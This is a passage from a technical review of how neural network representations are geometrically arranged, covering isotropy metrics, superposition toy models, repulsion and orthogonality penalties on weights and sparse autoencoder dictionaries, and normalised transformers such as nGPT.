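The derivation fails when it replaces equal variances with large distances. IsoScore depends on the cosine between the list of variances and a list of ones, but Mickus and Attieh acknowledge ignoring the denominator of this cosine. Without the denominator, only the total variance matters. For unit vectors, this total is highest whenever the mean is zero, so the 2d clusters also maximise the simplified objective.

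A weaker version of the claim is true. After centring, k clusters that have each shrunk to a point span at most k − 1 dimensions, so they can't be isotropic in d dimensions unless k is at least d + 1. One experiment sorted film reviews into two classes using 384-dimensional embeddings. Shrinking each class to a point leaves the embeddings on a single line, so IsoScore had to fall.

Data with only two classes can be isotropic if the classes don't shrink to points. Suppose two equally large classes lie at +1 and −1 on one axis, and both have variance 1 along each of the other 383 axes. The covariance is the identity and a hyperplane separates the classes perfectly, but the silhouette score is only about 0.003 because distances within classes are almost as large as those between them. Isotropy therefore conflicts with having a few tight clusters, but it is compatible with linear classification.

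Next-token prediction has many more classes than dimensions, so classification alone doesn't force a language model's hidden states to be anisotropic, but unequal word frequencies might. If the 2d clusters have different sizes, the variance along each axis equals the share of points on it, so axes with common classes have more variance than axes with rare ones.

GeoLAN's penalty can't detect these clusters either. The variance of the 2d clusters along any unit vector u is (u₁² + … + u_d²)/d = 1/d, so the penalty is zero, as it is for an evenly filled sphere. For concept extraction, though, the two arrangements are opposite extremes, because every point in the clustered arrangement lies on a single readable direction, while a perfectly uniform sphere has no preferred directions for an SAE to find. Strict uniformity therefore rules out the more readable arrangement.

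### Do small models need the crowding?

Pan and Woodard interpret the Gemma-3-1B result as a "scale floor". In their view, a small model has to store many features in few dimensions, so unrelated concepts must share directions, and a penalty that spreads out the states disrupts this compression.

This argument rests on a confusion between hidden states and feature directions. Superposition requires feature directions to overlap, but it doesn't require the states to crowd together. The opening section's three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one is active at a time, each equally often, the states have mean zero and variance 1/2 in every direction, so they are isotropic. Crowding the states into fewer dimensions makes superposition harder, because the same features then interfere more.

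The measurements don't support a scale floor either. Gemma-3-1B's cone concentration was not significantly higher than the baseline's (p = 0.14) or the control's (p = 0.23), and its average over all layers hardly differed from the control's. The model's accuracy on the exam questions was about 25%, the level expected from guessing, so the test could hardly have revealed any damage. Meyer and Buys changed the same model's cosine and isotropy as intended, and its average score stayed within 0.2 points of ordinary further training, but it was also close to guessing on most of their tasks. The gains that Liu and colleagues found from dispersion in GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are stronger evidence, since both models are smaller than Gemma-3-1B. In OLMo 3, crowding was also strongest before training, when the model had no learned features to compress.

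Crowding also occurs in large models. In Pan and Woodard's baselines, cone concentration rises with size within the Gemma family, from 85% at 1B to 88% at 4B and 98% at 12B. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the token embeddings of six large models and found that those of GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic set. But *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (2024) found that anisotropy increased as text became harder to compress, and that this effect was weaker in larger models.

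Kulkarni and colleagues provide the best evidence that small models can benefit from settings that cause crowding. Their smallest models, with 4 and 8 million parameters, predicted text best with weak weight decay, which also gave the output vectors a low effective rank. They suggest that strong weight decay restricts a small model's already limited capacity, in which case the low rank is a by-product of weak decay. However, the 4-million-parameter models with the lowest rank lost the most accuracy when the researchers stored their weights at lower precision.

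## Repulsion between feature directions in superposition

When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, ordinary training already makes the feature directions repel one another, because overlapping directions cause errors. Spreading out examples doesn't determine where those directions lie. Elhage and colleagues designed a network small enough to show how the repulsion between feature directions works and where it stops.

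### A network with too few dimensions

Each input to this toy model is a list of n feature values, most of them 0 and the rest random numbers between 0 and 1. A linear layer multiplies each value by that feature's direction and adds up the results, which gives an activation h in d dimensions. The network then estimates feature i as

ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the same direction that stored the feature and bᵢ is a learned constant called the bias. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimates and the original values, with more weight on more important features.

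Suppose all features are equally important and only one is active, with value 1. Added up over every choice of active feature, the loss is

sum over i of (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + sum over i ≠ j of ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

The left-hand sum rewards the network for representing each feature, and the right-hand sum penalises interference. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, and storing more features than dimensions never lowers it. The ReLU removes the penalty for negative overlaps, so if the biases are zero, two directions repel each other only while the angle between them is below 90 degrees. A contrastive loss keeps pushing two embeddings apart until they are opposite.

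With five equally important, rare features in two dimensions, the trained directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with cosine 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart, with cosine −0.81. When only one feature is active, with value 1, the model outputs 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and the ReLU sets the outputs for the other two features to zero. The squared error is 0.19, compared with 1.5 without the ReLU.

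A square would store four of the features perfectly and drop the fifth, for an average squared error of 0.20. The pentagon's error is only slightly lower, but a small negative bias widens the gap by reducing the readings of 0.31. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement became a square that left out the rarer feature.

The bias has to stay small. Lengthening the directions to 1.20 and setting the bias to −0.45 would remove all the interference and still reconstruct a value of 1 correctly, but would reconstruct 0.5 as 0.28.

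In the pentagon, the error in the output also depends on which features occur together. If two neighbours are both active at 1, the network outputs 1.31 for each and 0 for the other three, so the right features are active but their values are too high. If two non-neighbours are both active at 1, their directions sum to 0.62 times the direction of the feature between them, so the network outputs 0.62 for that absent feature and only 0.19 for each active one.

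### Charges on a sphere

If every direction has length 1 and every bias is zero, only the interference term can change, so training amounts to arranging points on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons settle on a sphere. The forces differ because electrons repel at every distance and feature directions do not, but many of the solutions look alike.

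With 400 features in 30 dimensions, the directions formed small regular shapes, each in its own subspace. Directions in different shapes were perpendicular, so features interfered only within their own group. A feature's share of a dimension is

‖wᵢ‖² ÷ sum over j of (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes i itself. In a pentagon this is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 2/5. The trained features clustered at this value and at those for tetrahedra (3/4), triangles (2/3), opposite pairs (1/2) and square antiprisms (3/8), which are cubes with one face twisted by 45 degrees.

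Opposite pairs of feature directions appeared over a wide range of sparsity. A d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d directions with no positive cosines between them. Opposite pairs along perpendicular axes reach that limit, so they store twice as many features as there are dimensions, without interference as long as only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues caution that the neat shapes may be partly specific to the toy model.

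### Minimum hyperspherical energy

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy*, turned the Thomson problem into a training penalty. They treat the weight vectors of the neurons in one layer as charges, scale them to length 1 and add their energy to the loss:

energy = sum over i ≠ j of 1 ÷ ‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖ˢ

Setting s = 1 gives the Thomson problem. Larger values of s concentrate the repulsion on near neighbours, and as s approaches infinity, only the smallest distance matters. For s = 0, the penalty becomes the sum of log(1/‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖), which is lowest when the product of all the distances is largest.

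Two vectors in a plane minimise this energy by pointing in opposite directions, but Liu and colleagues regard opposite vectors as redundant in a hidden layer. Their "half-space" version adds the negative of every weight vector to the set before computing the energy, so two vectors end up perpendicular. They don't use it on the output layer, where opposite vectors can represent different classes.

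The half-space version would be a poor choice for feature directions in superposition because it rules out opposite pairs. For four features in a plane, it places their lines 45 degrees apart. Whichever way the vectors point along those lines, at least one pair has a cosine of 0.71, so when one feature is present, another falsely reads as strongly present too. The ordinary energy arranges the vectors in a square, which has no such interference.

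In Liu and colleagues' experiments, repelling the weights improved accuracy on new images. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the half-space penalty lowered the error rate from 47.72% to 35.16% in the narrowest network and from 25.45% to 21.83% in the widest. The narrowest network improved most, contrary to the "scale floor" that Pan and Woodard suggest for spreading out hidden states.

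*Learning with Hyperspherical Uniformity* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of spreading out weights. The table gives error rates on ImageNet for an 18-layer network.

| Penalty on the weight vectors | What it does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.95% |
| Orthogonality | Makes the vectors more nearly perpendicular | 32.65% |
| Minimum energy | Repels all pairs | 32.45% |
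| Polarization | Raises the total potential at the point where it is lowest | 32.32% |
| Covering | Shrinks the largest empty cap on the sphere | 32.28% |
| Gram determinant | Increases the determinant of the matrix of similarities | 32.16% |
| Separation | Repels only the closest pair | 32.06% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that separating near neighbours may matter more than spreading all the vectors evenly. This ranking is uncertain because an error rate near 32% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

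The energy-minimising arrangement of n vectors in d dimensions is known for some values of n. When n is at most d + 1, the vectors form a regular simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent), and the cosine between any two is −1/(n − 1). When n = 2d, they form the same opposite pairs as in the toy model.

*Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy* notes that the energy penalty has small gradients in high dimensions because random weight vectors are already nearly perpendicular there. To address this, the paper projects the vectors into a few dimensions and repels the projections from each other. It redraws the projections periodically so that the vectors don't become diverse in just one subspace.

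These experiments measure performance on tasks such as classification and face recognition, not whether neurons came to respond to single concepts. The energy also acts on neurons' weight vectors, while interpretability researchers look for feature directions. A neuron's weight vector determines which direction in the previous layer it responds to, but that layer's features may lie along other directions. In the toy model the two sets of vectors are the same, because the model uses the same vectors to store features and to read them out.

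### How much even spreading can gain

The opening section gave a lower bound on the total overlap between n unit vectors in d dimensions. Averaged over pairs, the bound is

mean squared cosine ≥ (n − d) ÷ (d(n − 1))

The derivation starts with the d × d matrix obtained by multiplying each vector by its own transpose and summing the results. Its eigenvalues sum to n, and their squares sum to the total of all squared cosines, including the n terms equal to 1 that come from comparing each vector with itself. That total is smallest, at n²/d, when every eigenvalue is n/d. Subtracting n and dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of distinct vectors gives the bound.

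For 16,384 directions in 2,048 dimensions, the square root of the bound is 0.0207, only 6% below the 0.0221 for random directions. The worst pairs leave more room for improvement, since the largest absolute cosine among 134 million random pairs is about 0.13.

But minimising the mean squared cosine doesn't guarantee that any particular pair will be separated. As with EmbeddingGemma 2's penalty on embeddings, it reaches its minimum even when each of 2,048 perpendicular directions appears eight times. An energy penalty rules out such duplicates because it is infinite when two vectors coincide.

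In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) connect equal eigenvalues to the shapes in the toy model. They ran the model 3,200 times with 1,024 features in 16 to 512 dimensions, and the features' shares of a dimension added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions. They prove that if the total is exact, the features split into groups in perpendicular subspaces, with equal eigenvalues within each group. Very sparse features departed slightly from this pattern. They have verified the condition only in toy models, so the theory may not carry over to real networks.

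In larger toy models, the question is more which features get a direction at all than which shape the directions form. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained networks on 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features had directions with lengths of order 1 and the rest had lengths near 0, even though all the features were equally frequent and important. Wider networks represented more features, until every feature had a direction. The width needed to represent all n features grows roughly in proportion to E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also found lengths near either 1 or 0, and used weight decay to change how many features a network represents.

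Guo and colleagues predict the loss well by treating interference as random noise. The variance of this noise is proportional to the number of active features times the mean squared cosine between feature directions. They use the lower bound for this mean. This lets us compare repulsion with sparsity. With 16,384 features in 2,048 dimensions, replacing random directions with perfectly even ones lowers the variance by an eighth, as does reducing the number of active features by an eighth.

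### Features that occur together

The calculations so far assume that features occur independently. When Elhage and colleagues trained the toy model on features that occur together, it represented them along perpendicular axes if there was room. With two sets of ten features sharing ten dimensions, where features in the same set occurred together, each set had its own perpendicular axes. When there was less room, the model placed features that occur together side by side and features that never occur together opposite each other.

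The pentagon explains both results. Positive interference between two active features makes the network overestimate them, while negative interference can hide both and make a third appear active. If two features are never active together, the negative interference between them does no harm. When features that occur together are active too often for the network to store them separately in the available space, it merges them and stores only their sum.

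Real text has more complicated correlations. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the toy model to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. The words are the features, so the true features are known. They mainly found that interference can help, because one word's presence is evidence for related words.

Twelve features, one for each month, show how overlap between directions can help reconstruction. Suppose their values always follow a cosine wave around the year, so that two numbers describe all twelve. If the directions are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order, each with squared length 1/6, a model without the ReLU reconstructs every value exactly. One-sixth of each reconstructed value comes from the month's own value, and the other five-sixths comes from overlaps with the other eleven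 directions.

The squared lengths of these directions add up to 2, whereas those of twelve separate directions of length 1 would add up to 12. Weight decay penalises squared length, so it favours the circle. In an experiment with similar artificial data, Prieto and colleagues found that a network with a ReLU arranged the directions in the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and perpendicular to each other when it had twelve.

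On Wikipedia text, the directions for the months formed a circle even in a network with 1,000 dimensions, and a linear readout explained 98% of the variance in the months. Related words formed clusters in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the network was trained with weight decay.

Reconstruction of rare words depended most on other words. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real passages, the network's reconstruction explained more than half of the word's variance, and interference from other words improved the estimate in 81% of the passages that contained it. When those other words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU kept the estimate at zero. The network can therefore use helpful interference while filtering out harmful interference.

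### What forced repulsion would destroy

None of these experiments added a penalty to push correlated features apart, but they suggest that one would do harm in a network with few dimensions to spare. Making the months perpendicular would use twelve dimensions where two are nearly enough, leaving less room for other features. Rare words such as "Beatles" would no longer be helped by their context, and the network might not represent them at all. In a network with room for every feature, the penalty would do little harm, since the directions become perpendicular without it.

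Relations between concepts would also become harder to see. The angles between the months' directions reveal the months' order, but if all twelve directions were perpendicular, the angles would be equal and wouldn't reveal any order. Ivanov and colleagues call such meaningful overlap structural interference, as opposed to incidental interference, where unrelated concepts such as marine biology and abstract algebra share dimensions because they rarely occur together. A penalty that depends only on angles can't distinguish the two.

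Uniform repulsion doesn't always erase structure, however. Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five concepts in three dimensions, where "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle and "heads" and "tails" are opposite each other on a perpendicular axis. This arrangement also solves the Thomson problem for five charges. As with images that swap places under a contrastive loss, swapping "rock" with "heads" leaves the energy unchanged, so the penalty permits the meaningful grouping but doesn't favour it.

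Separating correlated directions could still help with steering. The reading for "Christmas" was only 0.2 when it was the only word in the input, because the network relied on words such as "December" for the rest. This works on typical text, but it means adding the "December" direction to an activation also raises the reading for "Christmas". If the directions were perpendicular, the edit would not change that reading at the edited layer. Forced repulsion would therefore make control more independent but reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

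The effect of repulsion also depends on what counts as a feature. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around as on a clock. The embeddings of the numbers lie on circles, although no pair of numbers occurs together more often than any other. The features are sines and cosines, and each number's position on a circle gives their values. Removing these feature directions lowered accuracy from 100% to 3%, while removing everything else lowered it only to 94%. Pushing the sine and cosine directions apart would do no harm, but treating each number as a feature and making all 113 embeddings perpendicular would destroy the circles the network uses to add.

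Preserving clusters is not enough to make concepts readable, either. In the network trained on Wikipedia, even words whose values were reconstructed poorly, with less than 30% of their variance explained, were close to related words. Their positions reflected which words they tend to appear with, so a researcher could identify the topic of such a direction and still be unable to tell whether the word was present.

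## Orthogonality penalties on concept dictionaries

Once a model is trained, researchers can also apply repulsion to the directions in an SAE's dictionary, usually without changing the model. The argument for this is based on two faults that become common in large dictionaries.

### Why sparsity produces similar directions

In feature splitting, several narrow entries replace a broad one. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "mathematics" feature that splits into "algebra", "geometry" and others. In feature absorption, the broad entry remains but has arbitrary gaps. An entry for words starting with S might stay inactive on "short" because a separate entry for that word activates instead. Anyone using the broad entry to detect words starting with S would miss "short" without warning.

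Training an SAE for sparsity encourages absorption. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular unit directions, one for the initial letter and one for the word. The accurate code has two active entries, each with value 1. If the SAE instead learns the diagonal between the two directions, a single entry with value 1.41 reconstructs the activation exactly. This uses one fewer active entry and lowers the sum of the entries, which some SAEs penalise, from 2 to 1.41. For the same reason, an SAE can merge "red" and "square" into one entry for "red square", a fault called feature composition. An early post, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, warned that sparsity penalties favour common combinations over individual features.

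The diagonal direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the letter direction. Splitting also produces similar directions, since "algebra" and "geometry" share a component. Similar dictionary directions can therefore be a sign of these faults, but related true features, such as the months of the year, also have similar directions.

### OrtSAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add a penalty on similar directions to the SAE's training loss. At each step they divide the dictionary at random into chunks and compute

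penalty = mean over i of (highest cosine between dᵢ and any other direction in its chunk)²

With 65,536 entries in eight chunks, any two directions share a chunk in about one of every eight training steps, or roughly 30,000 times in total. Working in chunks keeps the amount of computation proportional to dictionary size. Opposite directions are not penalized, which suits SAEs whose activations can't be negative.

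On layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B, with 70 entries active on average, the penalty reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15%. The table shows results for layer 20 of two models. The ordinary SAE is a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, which encourages the smallest one to learn broad features.

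| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Mean cosine to nearest neighbour | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | 84.3% | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| Gemma 2 2B, OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 76.9% | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3 8B, Matryoshka | 72.2% | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 |
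| Llama 3 8B, OrtSAE | 76.2% | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

OrtSAE more than halves absorption and lowers explained variance by less than one percentage point. Its directions are almost as far apart as random ones, which in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.09 with their nearest neighbours. In one example, an entry from an ordinary SAE that was active only on "Queen" was close to the sum of two OrtSAE directions, one for the word and one for titles and royalty in general.

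The drop in absorption is the more convincing result, because the absorption test measures which entries are active on which words, while the composition score depends only on the dictionary. The composition score uses a meta-SAE, a second SAE trained on the directions of the first. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) introduced this method. A dictionary direction counts as composite if the meta-SAE can rebuild it from a few shared directions. Nearly perpendicular directions have little in common, so the penalty lowers the score whether or not the entries match single concepts, and a dictionary of random directions would also score well.

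Korznikov and colleagues also report that 9% of OrtSAE's directions had no counterpart in the ordinary SAE with a cosine of 0.2 or more, while 1.5% of the ordinary SAE's directions had no such counterpart in OrtSAE. Random directions would also lack a counterpart. In their own runs, Jin and colleagues found that 4.61% of OrtSAE's entries were dead, compared with 0.06% of the ordinary SAE's. If dead entries keep nearly random directions, they could account for a good part of the 9%.

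Automated interpretability scores were about the same with and without OrtSAE's orthogonality penalty. The clearest practical gain was in switching off SAE entries to remove spurious cues from a classifier, such as gender from a classifier of professions. The score on this task rose from 0.308 to 0.322 in Gemma and from 0.103 to 0.151 in Llama. OrtSAE brought no improvement on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether an edit can change one attribute of a city, such as its country, without changing others.

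### An almost orthogonal dictionary inside the model

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, make the model itself use the dictionary. They start from a trained SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 entries, 20 of them active per token, and train it further with the penalty

λ × sum over pairs i < j of (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

computed at each step on 1,024 randomly chosen entries. Unlike OrtSAE's penalty, this one also pushes opposite directions towards a right angle. They then insert the SAE after layer 13 of 26, freeze its dictionary and fine-tune the model around it on mathematics problems. All information now passes through the SAE, so its directions are the ones that later layers receive.

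Miller and colleagues assume that the model reads each feature by a dot product, so editing one feature shifts the readings of any that overlap with it. They prove an upper bound on the resulting output error that falls as the average squared cosine between features falls. However, the bound can't become small for a dictionary of this size, because the squared cosines between one direction and all the others sum to at least 27.4 on average. Random directions already give 28.4, so any practical benefit has to come from separating particular pairs.

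To test how the penalty affects interventions, Miller and colleagues found 12 entries for male first names and took 30 word problems about men. Whenever the entry for the original name was active, they set it to zero and switched on the entry for another name. The share of answers containing the new name rose steadily with the penalty, from 62.2% with no penalty to 74.9% at the largest weight, λ = 0.0001. It also rose in a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B.

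The evidence on side effects is weaker. The share of the original answer's tokens that reappeared in the same order after the swap was 0.763 without the penalty, 0.746 and 0.730 at the two middle weights, and 0.773 at the largest. Changes in which SAE entries were active followed the same pattern and were slightly smaller than without the penalty only at the largest weight. Accuracy on the mathematics problems did not change significantly, but as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, this is a lenient test because a person's name doesn't affect the answer.

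Interpretability did not improve. A language model matched descriptions of entries to the right text snippet 37–47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, with no significant difference between penalty weights. At the largest weight, the SAE used about a third fewer entries than without the penalty. This reduction might itself make swaps cleaner by removing near-duplicates. Each weight had only one training run, and the reported error bars cover variation between examples, not between runs.

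### Overlap without interference

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, object that the angle between two directions says little about how much they interfere in practice. They define

effective interference = cosine × share of inputs with both entries active × mean product of their values on those inputs

Suppose one pair of dictionary entries has a cosine of 0.5 and both are active on one input in 10,000, while another pair has a cosine of 0.05 and both are active on one input in 100. If the activation values are similar, the second pair interferes ten times as much on average, but a penalty on squared cosines is 100 times larger for the first pair.

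Their theory predicts which pairs of directions training will make perpendicular without any penalty. In the simplest SAE, the encoder has no bias and estimates each entry's coefficient as the dot product of the activation with that entry's dictionary direction. If the activation is zᵢdᵢ + zⱼdⱼ, the estimate for entry i is zᵢ plus zⱼ times the cosine of the angle between dᵢ and dⱼ. This is correct only if the cosine is zero, so training pushes the two directions towards a right angle. If two entries are never active together, this error doesn't arise, so their directions can overlap.

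Other parts of the SAE can correct the error instead. If the cosine is 0.3 and zⱼ averages 2 whenever entry i is active, the reading is too high by 0.6 on average, and a bias of −0.6 cancels this. If zᵢ averages 3, an encoder gain of 0.83 corrects the average without a bias. An encoder with its own directions can remove the error entirely in simple cases. For dictionary directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the reading vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recover both values exactly.

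Costa and Tolooshams trained several types of SAE on activations from the language model Pythia-160M. Overlap across the whole dictionary grew during training, while effective interference fell from its peak. In the simplest SAEs, feature pairs that were often strongly active together had cosines near zero. In SAEs with a bias, an adjustable gain or a separate encoder, many such pairs kept positive cosines. These results support the theory but don't test an orthogonality penalty. Costa and Tolooshams also caution that effective interference doesn't measure interpretability or how well a representation works.

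The objection applies less to some uses of the penalty. In a fully absorbed pair, the "starts with S" entry is inactive whenever the "short" entry is active, so the pair has no effective interference. A penalty limited to pairs that are active together would therefore miss absorption, the fault that OrtSAE reduces. The objection also applies less to steering, which can create combinations of features that ordinary inputs don't contain. A bias tuned to the average input won't cancel the error from an unusually large edit, so overlap that is harmless in normal use can still matter when steering.

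### Penalties that treat pairs differently

Jin and colleagues object that OrtSAE pushes directions apart equally hard whether their entries are common or rare, and may drive rare entries away from the right direction before they have settled. Their penalty, C2R, also compares each entry with its nearest neighbour in a random chunk, but multiplies the squared cosine by

‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖

where Zᵢ lists entry i's activations over the batch and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the length of that list. Negative cosines count as zero.

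The lengths penalize splitting a feature between entries. If a feature has the value 1 on eight inputs, a single entry that represents it has length √8, or 2.83, while two entries that represent it on four inputs each have a total length of 2 + 2 = 4. Ordinary sparsity penalties can't distinguish the two cases, since one entry is active per input in both. The weighting depends on how active the entries are, not on whether they are active together, so it differs from what Costa and Tolooshams propose to measure.

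Jin and colleagues compared the methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The cosines and absorption rates are means of five runs, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption. The last two columns give the score for removing spurious cues and the share of dead entries.

| SAE | Mean cosine to nearest neighbour | Absorption | Cue removal | Dead entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.06% |
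| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.117 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.086 | 4.61% |
| C2R | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.105 | 0.90% |

The intervals for OrtSAE and C2R overlap, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that C2R reduces absorption further. But C2R also had less absorption in all five other settings, which varied the model, layer and training data. On Llama 3 8B, absorption was 0.041 for C2R and 0.098 for OrtSAE. The lower share of dead entries fits the argument about rare features. C2R reconstructed activations about as well as the ordinary SAE, while the Matryoshka SAE did slightly worse.

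Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, likewise objects to treating all pairs alike. He trains a small meta-SAE alongside the main one and penalises the main SAE when the meta-SAE can rebuild its directions easily. For a direction dᵢ with reconstruction d̂ᵢ, the penalty is

exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖²/σ²)

where σ sets how close a reconstruction must be to count. A direction therefore incurs a penalty for being a combination of a few widely shared directions, even if no single neighbour is close to it.

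Levinson compared an SAE trained with this penalty to an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 large, but not to OrtSAE. On average, the correlation between two entries being active was 7.5% weaker with the penalty. An automated interpretability score rose 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, but reconstruction error rose 9.3%. With a penalty about three times as strong, the correlations were stronger than in the ordinary SAE, and the error increased by 13–20%. Levinson attributes this to too strong a penalty separating directions whose similarity reflects real structure in the data.

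His examples also show how hard it is to tell a correction from a new fault. In Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary entry for "cookies" covered both baking and web browsers. The new SAE separated the two meanings but used two entries for the browser meaning, which looks like feature splitting.

### Does a tidier dictionary describe the model better?

The usual argument for near-orthogonality is that an activation has infinitely many possible decompositions, and that without this constraint an SAE may miss the true features. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) traces the argument to a post from 2024. A classical theorem, which Miller and colleagues restate, seems to support it. If no two directions have an absolute cosine above μ, a decomposition with K active entries is the only one that sparse whenever

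K < ½(1 + 1/μ)

For 70 active entries, μ would have to be below 0.0072. But 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions have a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.020, so no dictionary of that size can meet the condition. Sparse decompositions may still be unique for typical activations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Low cosines between features aren't a reliable sign of low absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have higher cosines than OrtSAE but less absorption. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.026, the lowest of any version they compared in that experiment, but the mean cosine to the nearest neighbour rose to 0.566 and reconstruction got worse. A variant without the cosine weighting had the highest interpretability score of all the versions (0.987) and by far the worst reconstruction.

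If the true feature directions are not perpendicular, a perpendicular dictionary can misdescribe them, either by activating entries for absent features or by adding reconstruction error. Suppose two features have directions with a cosine of 0.6 and usually occur separately. To make the dictionary directions perpendicular, we can rotate each of them outwards by 18.4 degrees. When only the first feature is present, with value 1, an exact reconstruction needs 0.95 of the first entry and 0.32 of the second, so the second entry is active although its feature is absent. If the SAE uses only the first entry, it loses 10% of the input's squared length.

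OrtSAE loses little explained variance, which suggests that much of the overlap between directions in ordinary dictionaries isn't needed for reconstruction. But good reconstruction doesn't show that OrtSAE's directions are the true ones. The synthetic benchmarks from the opening section can't show this either, because their true directions are random and therefore nearly perpendicular, which favours an orthogonality penalty. A fairer benchmark would include features with similar directions.

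Dictionaries can also be judged by the stability of their features, which doesn't depend on angles. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* argues that if a true set of features exists, larger SAEs should recover more features that stay the same as the dictionary grows, and reports this pattern in two large embedding models. The comparisons of OrtSAE, C2R and MetaSAEs don't report whether separate runs with the penalty find the same features more often than runs without it. Finding different features isn't always a failure, since Paulo and Belrose found that features unique to one run are often interpretable.

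Other designs require orthogonality only where it has a specific purpose. The SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) selects one direction at a time, subtracts its contribution and looks for the next direction in what remains. A broad feature and a narrower one can then have similar dictionary directions, because the second only has to account for what the first left over. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap only between one top-level feature's encoder direction and another's dictionary direction. This discourages duplicate entries for broad concepts such as "dog" without forcing apart the narrower features beneath them.

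## Fixing length without repulsion: normalised transformers and steering by rotation

Normalised transformers keep hidden states and weight vectors at length 1 but train only on next-token prediction, with no added term that pushes vectors apart. They therefore show the effects of fixing length without repulsion.

### How each layer moves on the sphere

An ordinary transformer alternates attention blocks with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. It adds each block's output to the hidden state h, whose length is free to grow. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, replaced this addition with

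h ← Norm(h + α(b − h))

where Norm scales a vector to length 1, b is the block's output, also scaled to length 1, and α is a learned step size for each coordinate. Suppose h is (1, 0), b is (0, 1) and α is 0.25 for both coordinates. The expression in brackets is (0.75, 0.25), which Norm scales to (0.95, 0.32), so the state has turned 18 of the 90 degrees towards b. In trained models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, the average step size was 0.20 to 0.25 for attention and 0.32 to 0.37 for feed-forward blocks.

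After every training step, nGPT also rescales weight vectors to length 1. These are the token embeddings, the output vectors, and whichever rows or columns of the attention and feed-forward matrices have as many entries as the hidden state. The dot product of a hidden state and an output vector is then a cosine. Using cosines alone as scores would make every prediction far too uncertain, because with 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and scores between −1 and 1, no token could have a probability above 0.015%. To restore the missing scale, the model multiplies each token's score by a learned factor and uses similar factors inside the blocks. These factors are the same for every input.

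In an ordinary transformer, later blocks turn h less when h is longer. Each block normalises h before processing it, so doubling the length of h leaves the block's output unchanged but roughly halves the angle by which that output turns h. In nGPT, α controls this angle instead.

### From twentyfold to twofold

Loshchilov and colleagues reported that nGPT reached the same loss as an ordinary GPT with about 4 times fewer training tokens on passages of 1,000 tokens, 10 times fewer on passages of 4,000 and 20 times fewer on passages of 8,000. Each training step took 80% longer at 4,000 tokens and 60% longer at 8,000, so nGPT reached that loss only about 6 and 12 times faster.

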